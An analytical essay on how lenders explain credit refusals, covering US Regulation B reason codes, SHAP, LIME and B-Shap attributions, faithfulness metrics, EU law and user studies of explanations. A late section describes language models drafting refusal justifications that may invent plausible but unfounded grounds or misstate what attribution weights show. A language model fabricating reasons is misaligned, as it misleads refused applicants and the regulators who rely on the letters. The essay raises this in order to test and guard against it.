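Congress introduced this duty in 1976. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes. Lenders who have to explain their decisions should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn where they fell short can improve their records or correct errors.

The reasons must be specific. The regulation, as quoted on BankersOnline, a site for bank staff, does not let a lender simply cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that her score was too low. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of Regulation B, adds more detailed requirements:

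- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- If a scoring system refused the applicant, the lender may name only factors in that system and may not leave out any principal reason. This applies even if the connection with repayment is unclear, as with the age of a car.
- If the lender uses both a score and human judgement, the reasons must come from whichever part she failed.
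- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help her.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt her. "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".

These rules require a lender to give the actual reasons for its decision, even if other reasons would also justify it. If the model refused the applicant before anyone compared her income with her expenses, the lender could not send her the letter about being $170 short every month, even if every figure in it was correct.

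The commentary also describes two ways to select reasons from a scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants. A lender may use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either's.

Both methods assume that the model assigns each factor its own points, but neural networks and boosted-tree models do not. Lenders want attribution methods mainly because these methods can supply a substitute for the points.

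### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must still give applicants specific reasons when an algorithm is too complex for the lenders to identify those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample letters if the listed reasons are inaccurate.

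The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it explained that it now issues guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". It also said that much of its past guidance conflicted with the statutes, but the two documents it criticised individually were about other subjects.

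The duty has not changed, because it comes from the statute and the regulation. Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal left the official commentary intact. In practice, the withdrawal probably affects enforcement, which now depends more on the states and other federal regulators.

The CFPB published a final rule changing Regulation B on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. KPMG (2026) reports that a second rule that year covered data on small-business lending.

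The April rule did not change the notice requirements. If a model refuses every applicant from one postcode, the effect on a racial group is no longer enough for a claim under Regulation B, but the lender must still name the postcode in its letter if it was a principal reason for the refusal.

### From weights to a letter

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the lender's model adds up points on four factors, and the total is the applicant's estimated chance of repayment in percent. The lender first has to choose a reference to compare her with. This table gives her points and the averages that the two official methods use:

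| Factor | Applicant | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection accounts | 10 | 24 | 12 |
| Income | 15 | 24 | 22 |
| Use of card limit | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Time in job | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Total | 71 | 91 | 81 |

Next, the lender computes each factor's contribution. In a model that only adds points, a factor's Shapley value is her points for that factor minus the reference's. Compared with all applicants, she gets −14 for the collection account, −9 for income, 0 for card use and +3 for her job, as in the first sample letter. Compared with applicants who just passed, she gets −2, −7, −4 and +3 for the same factors.

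The lender then ranks the factors and reports only the top few. If it gives two reasons, the comparison with all applicants produces "collection account, income", while the comparison with those who just passed produces "income, card use". The collection account is the main reason in the first letter and is missing from the second, although her application and the model are the same. This happens because, in this example, most people who just pass also have a collection account and make up for it by using less of their card limit.

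The choice matters to her. A clean record must be worth at least the overall average of 24 points, so getting the collection account removed would raise her estimate to 85% or more, enough for the loan. The letter that omits the phone bill tells her to work on her income and card use. Raising her income to match the just-passing applicants would take her only to 78%, so she would have to improve her card use too. A longer letter would solve this problem, because the collection account is third on that list.

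Grouping related features can also change the reasons. Suppose the model has three inputs for card use (the balance, the limit and the share of the limit used), which contribute −1.5, −1.5 and −1 relative to applicants who just passed. Ranked separately, each has a smaller effect than the collection account (−2), which would therefore be the second reason. If the three are grouped, their total of −4 makes card use the second reason instead.

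Finally, the lender translates each factor into a reason code, a standard phrase from a fixed list. The CFPB's sample form lists 23 reasons and has one open-ended entry, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" closely fits one of the applicant's factors. If nothing on the list fits her card use, the lender can write its own phrase. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that some institutions are trying out language models that turn SHAP values into text for staff, and warns that the text may be plausible but may not describe the model accurately.

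LIME does not let the lender choose a reference in this way. Its default weights compare the applicant's bin with the other bins across the whole range of past applicants. This is closer to the official comparison with all applicants than to the official comparison with people who just passed.

### Three tests that can disagree

A regulator might want to check whether a letter is faithful to the model. Researchers have proposed many tests for this, but Shanklin and colleagues show that three well-known ones can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

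Let s(x) be the model's score in favour of the decision being explained, φ the feature weights, and R the set of features that the explanation names. The tests are:

infidelity = average of [Σ φⱼIⱼ − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

For each change I to the input, infidelity measures the gap between the change in score predicted from the weights and the actual change, so lower is better. Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when only the named features are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when those features are removed, so higher is better.

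The paper's example has four yes-or-no features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The other scores needed for the tests are:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Each of three explanations names the two features with its largest weights:

| Weights | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
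|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The weights 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predict the effect of removing any single feature, so their infidelity is zero. But feature 1 matters mainly in combination with others, so features 1 and 2 produce a score of only 1 on their own, and the same explanation does worst of the three on sufficiency.

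Some researchers have concluded from such disagreements that the tests are too unreliable to use. Shanklin and colleagues disagree. In their view, an explanation can be accurate only about a definite claim, and a list of weights does not specify which claim it makes. The weights might predict how the score will change, identify features that the decision depends on, or identify features that are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in a common form and find that the tests differ in which altered inputs are used, what counts as success and how the results are combined. These choices should depend on how the explanation will be used.

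This seems at least partly right for refusal letters. A letter that lists reasons without numbers makes no prediction that can be checked with the infidelity metric. An applicant is likely to read it as a list of things to fix, which is closer to what comprehensiveness tests. So a bank that reports a good "faithfulness score" gives the regulator very little information unless it also names the test.

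### A bank's procedure and what the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues apply this analysis to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and that the bank later filed a patent application for. The procedure uses Baseline Shapley (B-Shap), the version of SHAP that compares the applicant with one fixed reference profile. It works on the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment.

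The bank first groups related features into factors that it can name in a letter. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds among these factors. It gives the factors with the largest contributions as the principal reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these reasons always do best on a particular faithfulness test. The test replaces various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and checks whether the score falls further when the group includes more of the named factors. Because the procedure selects the reasons that maximise the test result, a high result is not independent evidence for the procedure.

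They argue that the law supports using an approved profile close to the threshold as the reference, rather than some other profile. The letter should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and comparing her with such a profile shows where she fell short of qualifying. One of the official methods also uses people who just passed. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

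The argument is reasonable, but it does not make other references unlawful. The commentary equally accepts a comparison with all applicants. Applicants also do not always learn more from a reference near the threshold. In the points example, using one meant that a two-reason letter omitted the only factor whose improvement would have been enough by itself.

The law gives less guidance on factors that act together. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

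| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Reduction if she fixes only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B-Shap divides the joint effect equally, so a two-reason letter lists missed payments and recent applications, even though correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the card-use figure was a reporting error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

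Ranking factors by how much fixing each one alone would help does not always work. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would get zero and the letter would name neither. The two cases correspond to models A and B, where the applicant had to fix one problem or both. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle how to divide joint effects, and that a lender using B-Shap to divide them has to justify that choice. The problem is smaller when the letter has room for four reasons, because it would then name all four factors in the table.

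### What a factor adds to the rest of the record

Agus Sudjianto, one of the researchers behind the Wells Fargo procedure, has since studied a different measure. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) starts from the "weight of evidence" used in traditional scorecards, which compares how common a characteristic is among people who default and people who repay. Everyone with that characteristic gets the same value, so someone who uses 85% of their card limit is scored the same on that characteristic whether they have a clean fifteen-year record or a two-year record full of missed payments.

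The conditional version depends on the rest of the applicant's record:

conditional evidence = log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds given everything except this factor

Suppose 20% of people who match our applicant on everything else default. Learning about her collection account raises the estimate to 29%, so the odds of default rise from 0.25 to 0.41. The conditional evidence is the natural logarithm of the new odds divided by the old, about 0.49. A negative value would mean that the factor made her look safer.

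This number shows how much a factor adds to the prediction, but Sudjianto and Burakov stress that it is not a reason for refusal. If two entries record the same missed payment, each adds nothing once the other is known, so both get zero. A letter based on these values would leave out the missed payment. The values also don't always add up to the total evidence. In a simulation, they summed to about 0.8 on average for refused applicants, compared with a total of about 1.5.

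The simulation consisted of five sets of 300,000 artificial credit records, each with six groups of features. Because the researchers had written the formula for default, they could calculate the right answers. They trained a boosted-tree model, set a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20%, and applied grouped B-Shap to 400 refused applicants in each set. They compared each refused applicant with 50 others who had narrowly passed.

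With the same references, the leading reason was the same under the trained model and the true formula for 93% of refused applicants. The model's errors therefore seldom changed the leading reason, which is encouraging for lenders. But when the researchers replaced a random sample of people who had just passed with those most similar to the applicant, the leading reason changed for 32%. Both sets came from the same narrow band above the threshold, so a rule that the reference must be "close to passing" would not have determined the reason.

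They chose one person to describe in detail because the change for that person was especially large. This person had an account more than 90 days overdue, used 53% of a card limit of about $31,000 and had a credit history of more than 24 years. The table shows the three most important factors. Positive numbers count against the applicant.

| Factor | B-Shap, random references | B-Shap, similar references | Conditional evidence |
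|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.87 | 0.61 | 2.01 |
| Card borrowing | −0.07 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Age of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The random references also used 53% of their limits on average, so card borrowing hardly counted. The similar references had all missed payments too, but they used only 27% of their limits, which made card borrowing the main difference.

With the random references, a letter giving two reasons would name missed payments and the age of the credit history. The lender need not explain how a factor counted, so the letter could describe the second of these only as "length of credit history". Almost anyone would take that to mean their history was too short, when the model had penalised this person for a long one. The letter would mislead its reader even though it met the commentary's rule on wording. Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built this odd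 effect into the simulation, so it is not evidence that real models behave this way.

Conditional evidence has to be estimated in practice. The researchers compared two methods, both of which subtract the prediction of a model without the factor from the full model's prediction. One method trains that model on actual defaults, while the other, called projection, trains it to imitate the full model's probabilities. Projection was more accurate, with typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18 log-odds units, depending on the factor, against 0.15 to 0.21 for the first method. Projection's error was small for missed payments, whose true values varied by 0.78 between people, but for instalment debt its error of 0.09 was almost as large as the variation (0.10).

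Lenders face a further problem because they see repayment only for people they approved. In the simulation, an earlier approval policy had screened out many risky applicants. This screening changed the comparison population, which shifted the true conditional evidence for people the new model refused by an average of 0.54 for card borrowing and 0.74 for missed payments.

Sudjianto and Burakov also compared the two methods on FICO's data set of 9,443 real home-equity credit line records. The methods' estimates correlated strongly for card borrowing (0.87) and missed payments (0.84), but only weakly for instalment debt (0.35). Nobody knows the true values for these data, so the comparison does not measure how accurate either method is.

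### Do SHAP and LIME make complex models lawful?

Many researchers argue that attribution methods let lenders use more accurate models without breaking the rules. The best argument for this is that US law only requires the letter to name the right few factors. It does not require exact weights, the causes of default or advice on how to get the loan, though an applicant might want these. An attribution method can name the right factors even if its weights are somewhat off. The 93% agreement in the simulation supports this, though only for one well-fitted model and a fixed set of references.

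The published case for compliance often rests on weaker evidence. Rida (2019) argued in *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* that Shapley values make boosted trees acceptable under US bank regulators' requirements and could give refused applicants a clear explanation. The model was tested on one bank's car loans, where it had an 80% chance of ranking a random good borrower above a random defaulter, compared with 77% for the bank's existing model. Among the riskiest tenth of borrowers, it identified 3,561 defaulters, compared with 3,065 for the bank's model.

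Those results are evidence of better prediction. Rida's evidence for compliance is a set of SHAP charts, including one for a high-scoring applicant and one for a low-scoring applicant. Rida did not test whether the factors in the charts would make accurate reasons. The chart for the high-scoring applicant lists a low interest rate as a main factor, although the final model does not use the interest rate. In a refusal letter, such a mistake would break the rule that lenders may name only factors they actually scored.

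Other papers make similar claims for LIME. *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management* (2021) cites a warning from BaFin, the German financial regulator, that it would accept no "black box excuses", and presents SHAP and LIME as ways to reveal the reasoning behind a prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) offers a LIME chart as a personalised explanation of each applicant's decision. Producing a chart for every applicant is easy, but it does not establish that the chart shows the principal reasons. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* describes SHAP as widely adopted in credit risk and LIME as used in prototypes, "albeit with stability concerns".

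*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) trained a boosted-tree model on LendingClub loans and found a correlation of 0.996 between SHAP's rankings of its 18 features for 2017 and 2018 loans. This is useful to a bank that monitors its model, but like Lin and Wang's comparison of rankings, it does not test the reasons for individual refusals.

A more relevant test would start with a points-based scorecard, where a lender can apply the two official methods directly and count how often SHAP or LIME selects the same reasons. For a complex model, the lender could generate each letter several times, using a different defensible reference each time, and count how often the reasons change. It could also set the named factors to the reference's values and check whether the model would then approve the loan.

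## Technical explanation and legal justification in European credit law

A US lender must name the factors that actually counted most against an applicant. European law gives applicants a right to an "explanation" but leaves open what counts as one. Górski argues that a list of feature weights is not enough, and that applicants should also get a legal justification.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

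Suppose the applicant lives in the European Union and has the same record, with the amounts in euros. Four provisions might help her:

| Provision | What it gives her | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, its significance and its consequences | Applies |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a right to contest the decision | Applies |
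| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A clear explanation of the credit assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review | Applies since November 20 in countries that have put it into national law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably does not cover ordinary consumer loans |

Article 22 of the GDPR (General Data Protection Regulation) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) explains that a lender may use such a decision if a contract requires it, the applicant explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. The lender must then protect the applicant with safeguards such as human intervention and a right to contest the decision. The right "to obtain an explanation"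 appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble, so scholars have long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains such a right.

The Court of Justice has since decided two cases on the question, both about credit scores. The first, in December 2023, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). The Court held that an agency that only supplies a score can itself be making an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score (judgment quoted in Górski).

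In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that Article 15 entitles people to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Telling people how far different data would have changed the result may satisfy this, but handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation does not. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

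The Court's example of an adequate explanation resembles a counterfactual more than a LIME output. A counterfactual such as "With an income of €31,000 you would have got the loan" shows how a change in the data would have changed the result, which a LIME output such as "income ≤ €28,000: −0.09" does not show.

The newest of the four provisions is Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive. It covers any credit assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, so the applicant keeps her rights even if a loan officer makes the final decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her without delay about the refusal, the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. The lender must also give her an explanation if she asks.

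Article 18 also sets standards for the assessment. The lender must use relevant and accurate information on the applicant's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It may not use information from social networks or rely only on her credit history. It may lend only if she is likely to meet her obligations under the agreement.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Austria implemented this one in its Consumer Credit Act 2026, according to a press release from the Austrian retail association (Handelsverband, *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie*, 2026). Spain missed the November 20 deadline (Qué!, *Ley de crédito al consumo*, 2026). On October 1, the European Commission had called on Cyprus and 15 other member states to implement the directive fully (Κωστάκη, *Αιτιολογημένη γνώμη κατά Κύπρου και 15 κ-μ για μη κοινοποίηση μεταφοράς οδηγίας*, Cyprus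 News Agency, 2026). In a country without the national law, a consumer generally can't enforce the directive against a private bank and would have to rely on the GDPR.

### Does Article 86 of the AI Act reach credit scoring?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision about them is based on a high-risk AI system's output and they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that the high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those that assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud.

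However, the article's third paragraph limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already provides it, so Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans, but the directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000. Someone refused a mortgage after a partly automated assessment might therefore still need to rely on Article 86.

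It is also unclear whether Article 86 already covers credit models. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and most of it has applied since August 2 of that year, but the high-risk rules for Annex III systems will apply only from December 2, 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it is formally in force. But Section 1 contains the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, and a lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until this rule applies.

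### Górski's argument, premise by premise

Górski's paper is a legal argument about how to interpret these provisions and contains no new experiment. Górski's premise is that technical explanations serve developers, who use methods such as LIME and SHAP to look for bugs and biases. This is largely true of banks today, but a method's origin doesn't determine who else can benefit from it.

The next premise is that consumers need knowledge they can act on. The directive's text supports Górski well here, because the right to request a review is of little use to an applicant who has no arguments to put forward. But acting on an explanation could mean using it to get the loan next time or to show that this refusal was wrong, and the same explanation may not help with both.

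Górski then claims that weights do not supply this knowledge, because they require some training to read, may not be faithful to the model, and can confuse people who see an overall figure beside an individual result. This claim about what people understand needs evidence from people, and Górski cites several studies of lawyers.

The last premise comes from the philosophy of science, which distinguishes the context of discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) from the context of justification (the evidence and arguments that support it). Górski applies this distinction to judges. Intuition or bias may lead a judge to a verdict, but the written judgment has to rest on facts and law, and nobody expects it to describe the judge's brain activity. Górski thinks technical explanations often give applicants something like that description.

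A bank that uses a credit score also resembles a judge who hears an expert witness. Under Polish law, the expert's opinion does not bind the court. The court may nearly always follow it in practice, but it cannot justify a ruling merely by stating that an expert decided the matter. Górski would hold the bank to the same standard.

Górski concludes from these premises that "explanation" in Article 18(8) must include a legal justification. The article's wording partly supports this, because the explanation must cover the "significance and effects" of the automated processing as well as its logic. But the article never mentions legal reasons, and the paragraph on refusals does not require the lender to give any.

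Górski also relies on European guidelines for automated decisions, which list what a company should tell people: the categories of data, why they are relevant, and how the company builds and uses its profile of a person. Górski describes these elements as necessary, but State and colleagues describe them as suggestions for good practice. A lender could also cover every item without citing any lending term.

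National courts have sometimes accepted less. Górski reports that a Dutch appeals court required companies to disclose only the weights that apply across all cases. That ruling dates from 2023, before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which now takes precedence over it.

The rest of Article 18 may offer Górski a better argument. A member of staff who reviews a refusal has to check whether the lender used relevant and accurate information and whether the applicant is likely to repay. To do this properly, the reviewer must be able to say how the refusal meets those standards, and could also tell the applicant.

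Legal justification has a limit here because the directive forbids lenders to approve some applicants but never obliges them to approve anyone. If an applicant meets every legal standard and the lender still refuses, the only standard it can cite may be its own terms.

### One refusal in both forms

LIME's output for the applicant might look like this:

- Collection account: −0.14
- Income ≤ €28,000: −0.09
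- Four years in the same job: +0.03

A legal justification might read:

"You asked to borrow €10,000 and repay €320 a month. Your bank statements for January to March show an average of €2,000 a month coming in and €1,850 a month in regular spending. Section 4 of our lending terms requires your income to cover your regular spending and the new instalment. You would be €170 short each month, so we do not think you are likely to keep up the repayments, and the law on consumer credit does not allow us to lend to you. Software carried out part of this assessment. You may ask a member of staff to explain it, and you may also give us your view and request a review."

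The next table shows what each of them would help her dispute.

| Her objection | LIME output | Legal justification |
|---|---|---|
| The phone bill belongs to another woman | Yes, because it lists the collection account | No, because it does not mention the bill |
| The spending figure includes a one-off expense | No | Yes, because it gives the figure and the period |
| The lending term is unlawful or does not cover this loan | No | Yes, because it cites the term |
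| The conclusion does not follow from the facts | No, because it states no standard | Yes, because she can check the reasoning |
| The model uses something it should not, such as her postcode | Yes, if the list includes it | No |

Suppose €600 of her spending in those three months was a dentist's bill. Without it, her regular spending is €1,650 a month, and she would have €30 left after the instalment. The lender would then have to withdraw this ground for refusal or explain why it still applies. The weights in the LIME output don't give her an equally direct way to show that the refusal is wrong.

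Górski acknowledges, though, that technical explanations can sometimes help in a dispute. If an applicant learns that the model would have approved someone aged 50 or younger, she has evidence of age discrimination that she could use in court.

### What lawyers made of attributions

The premise that people can't use attributions rests partly on two earlier studies by Górski and colleagues. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence, Lawyer's Perspective* (2021), Górski and Ramakrishna showed lawyers passages of text in which LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM had highlighted the fragments most relevant to a model's classification. Grad-CAM uses a neural network's gradients to find the parts of the input that mattered. The lawyers were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure what to make of the highlights.

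Similarly, lawyers in a 2024 study of tax law found technical explanations completely unlike the material they normally worked with. Górski infers that such explanations need instructions for use, and warns that the instructions can introduce their own bias.

Górski's summary gives no sample size for either study. Both studies provide only indirect evidence about credit letters, because highlighted words in a legal text differ from an entry such as "income: −9 points", and people who are unfamiliar with a format may still be able to use it.

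State and colleagues studied a situation closer to the applicant's. They contacted about 30 experts on the GDPR and automated decisions, of whom nine completed a questionnaire. They also held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The experts took the role of a bank's in-house legal adviser and assessed explanations meant for an ordinary customer whom the bank had refused credit. The bank's model was a random forest trained on a corrected version of the German Credit data, with an accuracy of 81.5%.

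Each expert saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: SHAP values for the customer, counterfactual examples from a program called DiCE, or a pair of rules from LORE. One LORE rule described the refusal and the other described what would reverse it. The study did not include LIME. The table summarises the answers.

| Explanation | Experts | Did it help them understand the decision? | Could a customer use it to contest the decision? | Could a customer use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
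|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Little or not at all for some | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Yes for most, with open questions | Evenly split | Clearly not |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, with open questions | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Opinions ranged from not at all to very well | Experts disagreed or were undecided | Mixed |

The results for local SHAP are better than Górski's argument implies. One expert thought customers would at least know where to inquire further. Another comment was that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". By contrast, an expert who had seen the global chart could not build a coherent argument from it alone. In an interview, one participant called the explanations "a very good intermediate level before the final product".

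Rules did no better than weights here, which is a little surprising given their theoretical advantages. But only four experts saw the rules, and several participants asked for plain-text explanations regardless of which method they were shown. The answers also hardly differed between a case where the bank was right to refuse a customer and one where it was wrong to.

With only nine experts, the study can show what kinds of objections lawyers raise, but not how common they are. The experts also gave opinions about what an average customer could do, but the study did not test this with customers. Most importantly for Górski's argument, none of the experts saw a legal justification. The study therefore gives reasons to doubt that SHAP charts are enough, but does not show that a letter citing facts and lending terms would work better.

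### A true justification can hide the model

Judges are allowed to write down their reasons after deciding because a higher court can check those reasons without knowing what the judge was thinking. The same could be true of lenders. If the applicant really would be €170 short each month, and the lender refuses everyone in that position, the refusal is justified regardless of how her phone bill affected the model's output.

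If the lender checks affordability only after the model has refused someone, the refusal letter can cite a real shortfall that did not cause the refusal. Suppose 200 applicants would each fall €170 short of the affordability requirement, half of them from postcode A and half from postcode B. The model refuses 90 people from A and 20 from B. Staff then look for a lending term that supports each refusal, and all 110 letters correctly cite the shortfall. But 90 other people with the same shortfall got their loans, 80 of them from B. Nobody could detect this unequal treatment from a single letter, however accurate its figures. A regulator would have to examine the model or compare the refused applicants with the approved ones.

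Courts have accepted a separate justification in place of an explanation of how the model works. US courts have used COMPAS, a commercial system whose developer keeps its method secret, to predict whether an offender will commit further crimes. Górski explains that this secrecy was acceptable in a 2016 Wisconsin case because there was a separate rationale for the decision. Górski also cites the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families and officials deferred to the computer. A requirement to give legal reasons might have made those officials look at the facts. But if the tool also selected which families to investigate, that selection could still have been discriminatory even when the letters to families gave correct reasons.

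In other cases, the lender has no separate ground for refusing. Suppose another applicant can easily afford the instalment, but the model estimates her chance of repaying at 71%. Her letter might read: "Our terms require an estimated chance of repayment of at least 80%. Yours is 71%, so we cannot lend to you." This contains a fact, a contractual standard and a valid argument, but she can't dispute the 71% without knowing where it came from. The model's estimate is now one of the facts of the case, and the justification is incomplete until the lender explains that estimate. Górski's own comparison with expert witnesses leads to the same conclusion, since a court may not simply repeat what the expert said.

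A justification therefore needs to come with a faithful account of the model. Górski wants the right to explanation to cover both, but thinks that consumers have no use for the numerical weights. This leaves open what consumers should learn about the model.

For our applicant, two more sentences would fill most of the gap: "Our model also estimated your chance of repaying at 71%, and we require more than 80%. Without the phone bill on your credit report the estimate would have been 85%, but you would still have failed the income test." The lender can get the 85% figure by rerunning the model without the bill. The applicant could then dispute the phone bill, knowing that winning would not be enough. This kind of information is close to what the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

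Changing one factor at a time won't always be enough, because factors can act together and a lender could report only the changes that suit it. A regulator should therefore also be able to rerun the model.

### Justifications written by language models

Writing a separate justification for every refusal takes staff time, so lenders will be tempted to automate it. Górski suggests that a large language model could draft the justification from the applicant's file and the output of a technical explanation method. Górski also warns that such models can present false information as fact, and proposes adding a layer of logical rules that express expert knowledge of common credit cases. Górski describes this as a plan for future research and reports no test of it.

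A language model that drafts a justification has the same problem as the staff in the postcode example, because it starts with the outcome and then produces reasons for it. It also has no information about how the credit model reached its estimate unless the lender supplies some. If the lender supplies LIME weights, any errors in them will reappear in fluent prose. The language model may even make them worse by turning "collection account: −0.14" into "we refused you because of your collection account", which the weight does not support.

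In Arunkumar V's experiment with benefit refusals, language models often gave a true reason that would not have changed the outcome by itself. A lender would make the same mistake if its refusal letter cited the €170 shortfall to someone whom the model would have refused even without it. Such mistakes would be harder to catch in lending, because no program can supply the right answer when the decision depends on estimated risk.

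A program could check much of a drafted letter by comparing the figures with the applicant's file, confirming that section 4 exists and matches the letter's description of it, and redoing the arithmetic. The lender could test whether the language model invents grounds by giving it approved applications that meet every lending term, telling it that they were refused, and counting how often it writes a convincing refusal letter. A suitable model would report that it could find no ground for refusal.

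An even safer design would have ordinary software apply the lending terms and record which ones the applicant did not meet. The language model would then only put that record into words. The lender would probably still need a person to check the letter, because Article 18(8) makes the explanation part of the applicant's right to "human intervention".

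## What people do better or worse with each kind of explanation

The lawyers in State and colleagues' study had to guess how an ordinary customer would use a SHAP chart or a rule. Other researchers have given explanations to people and recorded what they did with them. These experiments measure four different things:

- Prediction: after seeing explanations of some decisions, can people predict what the model will do in other cases?
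- Error detection: do people accept the model's correct decisions and challenge its wrong ones?
- Comprehension: can people answer questions about the explanation, such as which feature mattered most?
- Opinion: how much do people say they trust the model or like the explanation?

The applicant needs to predict the model's decision when she is choosing between paying off the phone bill and looking for better-paid work, and to spot the error if the refusal was a mistake. Comprehension and opinion are easier to measure, but they help her only if they come with better predictions or better judgement, and in several of these experiments they did not.

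### Predicting what the model will do

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues ran the first comparison of Anchors and LIME with people, testing 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students looked at ten of a model's predictions without explanations and then predicted its output for ten new cases. They made predictions again after seeing one explanation, and a third time after seeing two. Each student used LIME on one dataset and Anchors on the other. The researchers asked them to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident.

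The next table shows how many cases the students answered and how many of those answers were correct. One model predicted income from census records, and the other predicted whether released prisoners would reoffend.

| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: correct | Reoffending: answered | Reoffending: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 55% | 64% | 83% |
| One from LIME | 89% | 68% | 55% | 98% |
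| One anchor | 43% | 100% | 25% | 98% |
| Two from LIME | 79% | 90% | 63% | 73% |
| Two anchors | 62% | 87% | 45% | 96% |

Students who used anchors were rarely wrong and took 10 to 19 seconds per prediction on average, compared with 24 to 38 seconds with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

However, this scoring favours explanations that lead people to answer less often. After one anchor, the students answered only 43% of the income cases. If they had guessed the rest at random, they would have got about 72% of all cases right, compared with 66% for LIME. By the same calculation, LIME is ahead after two explanations of the income model (81% to 73%) and after one explanation of the reoffending model (77% to 62%), while anchors are ahead after two explanations of the reoffending model (71% to 64%). Each method is therefore ahead in two of the four comparisons, though knowing when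 an explanation doesn't apply is still useful in itself.

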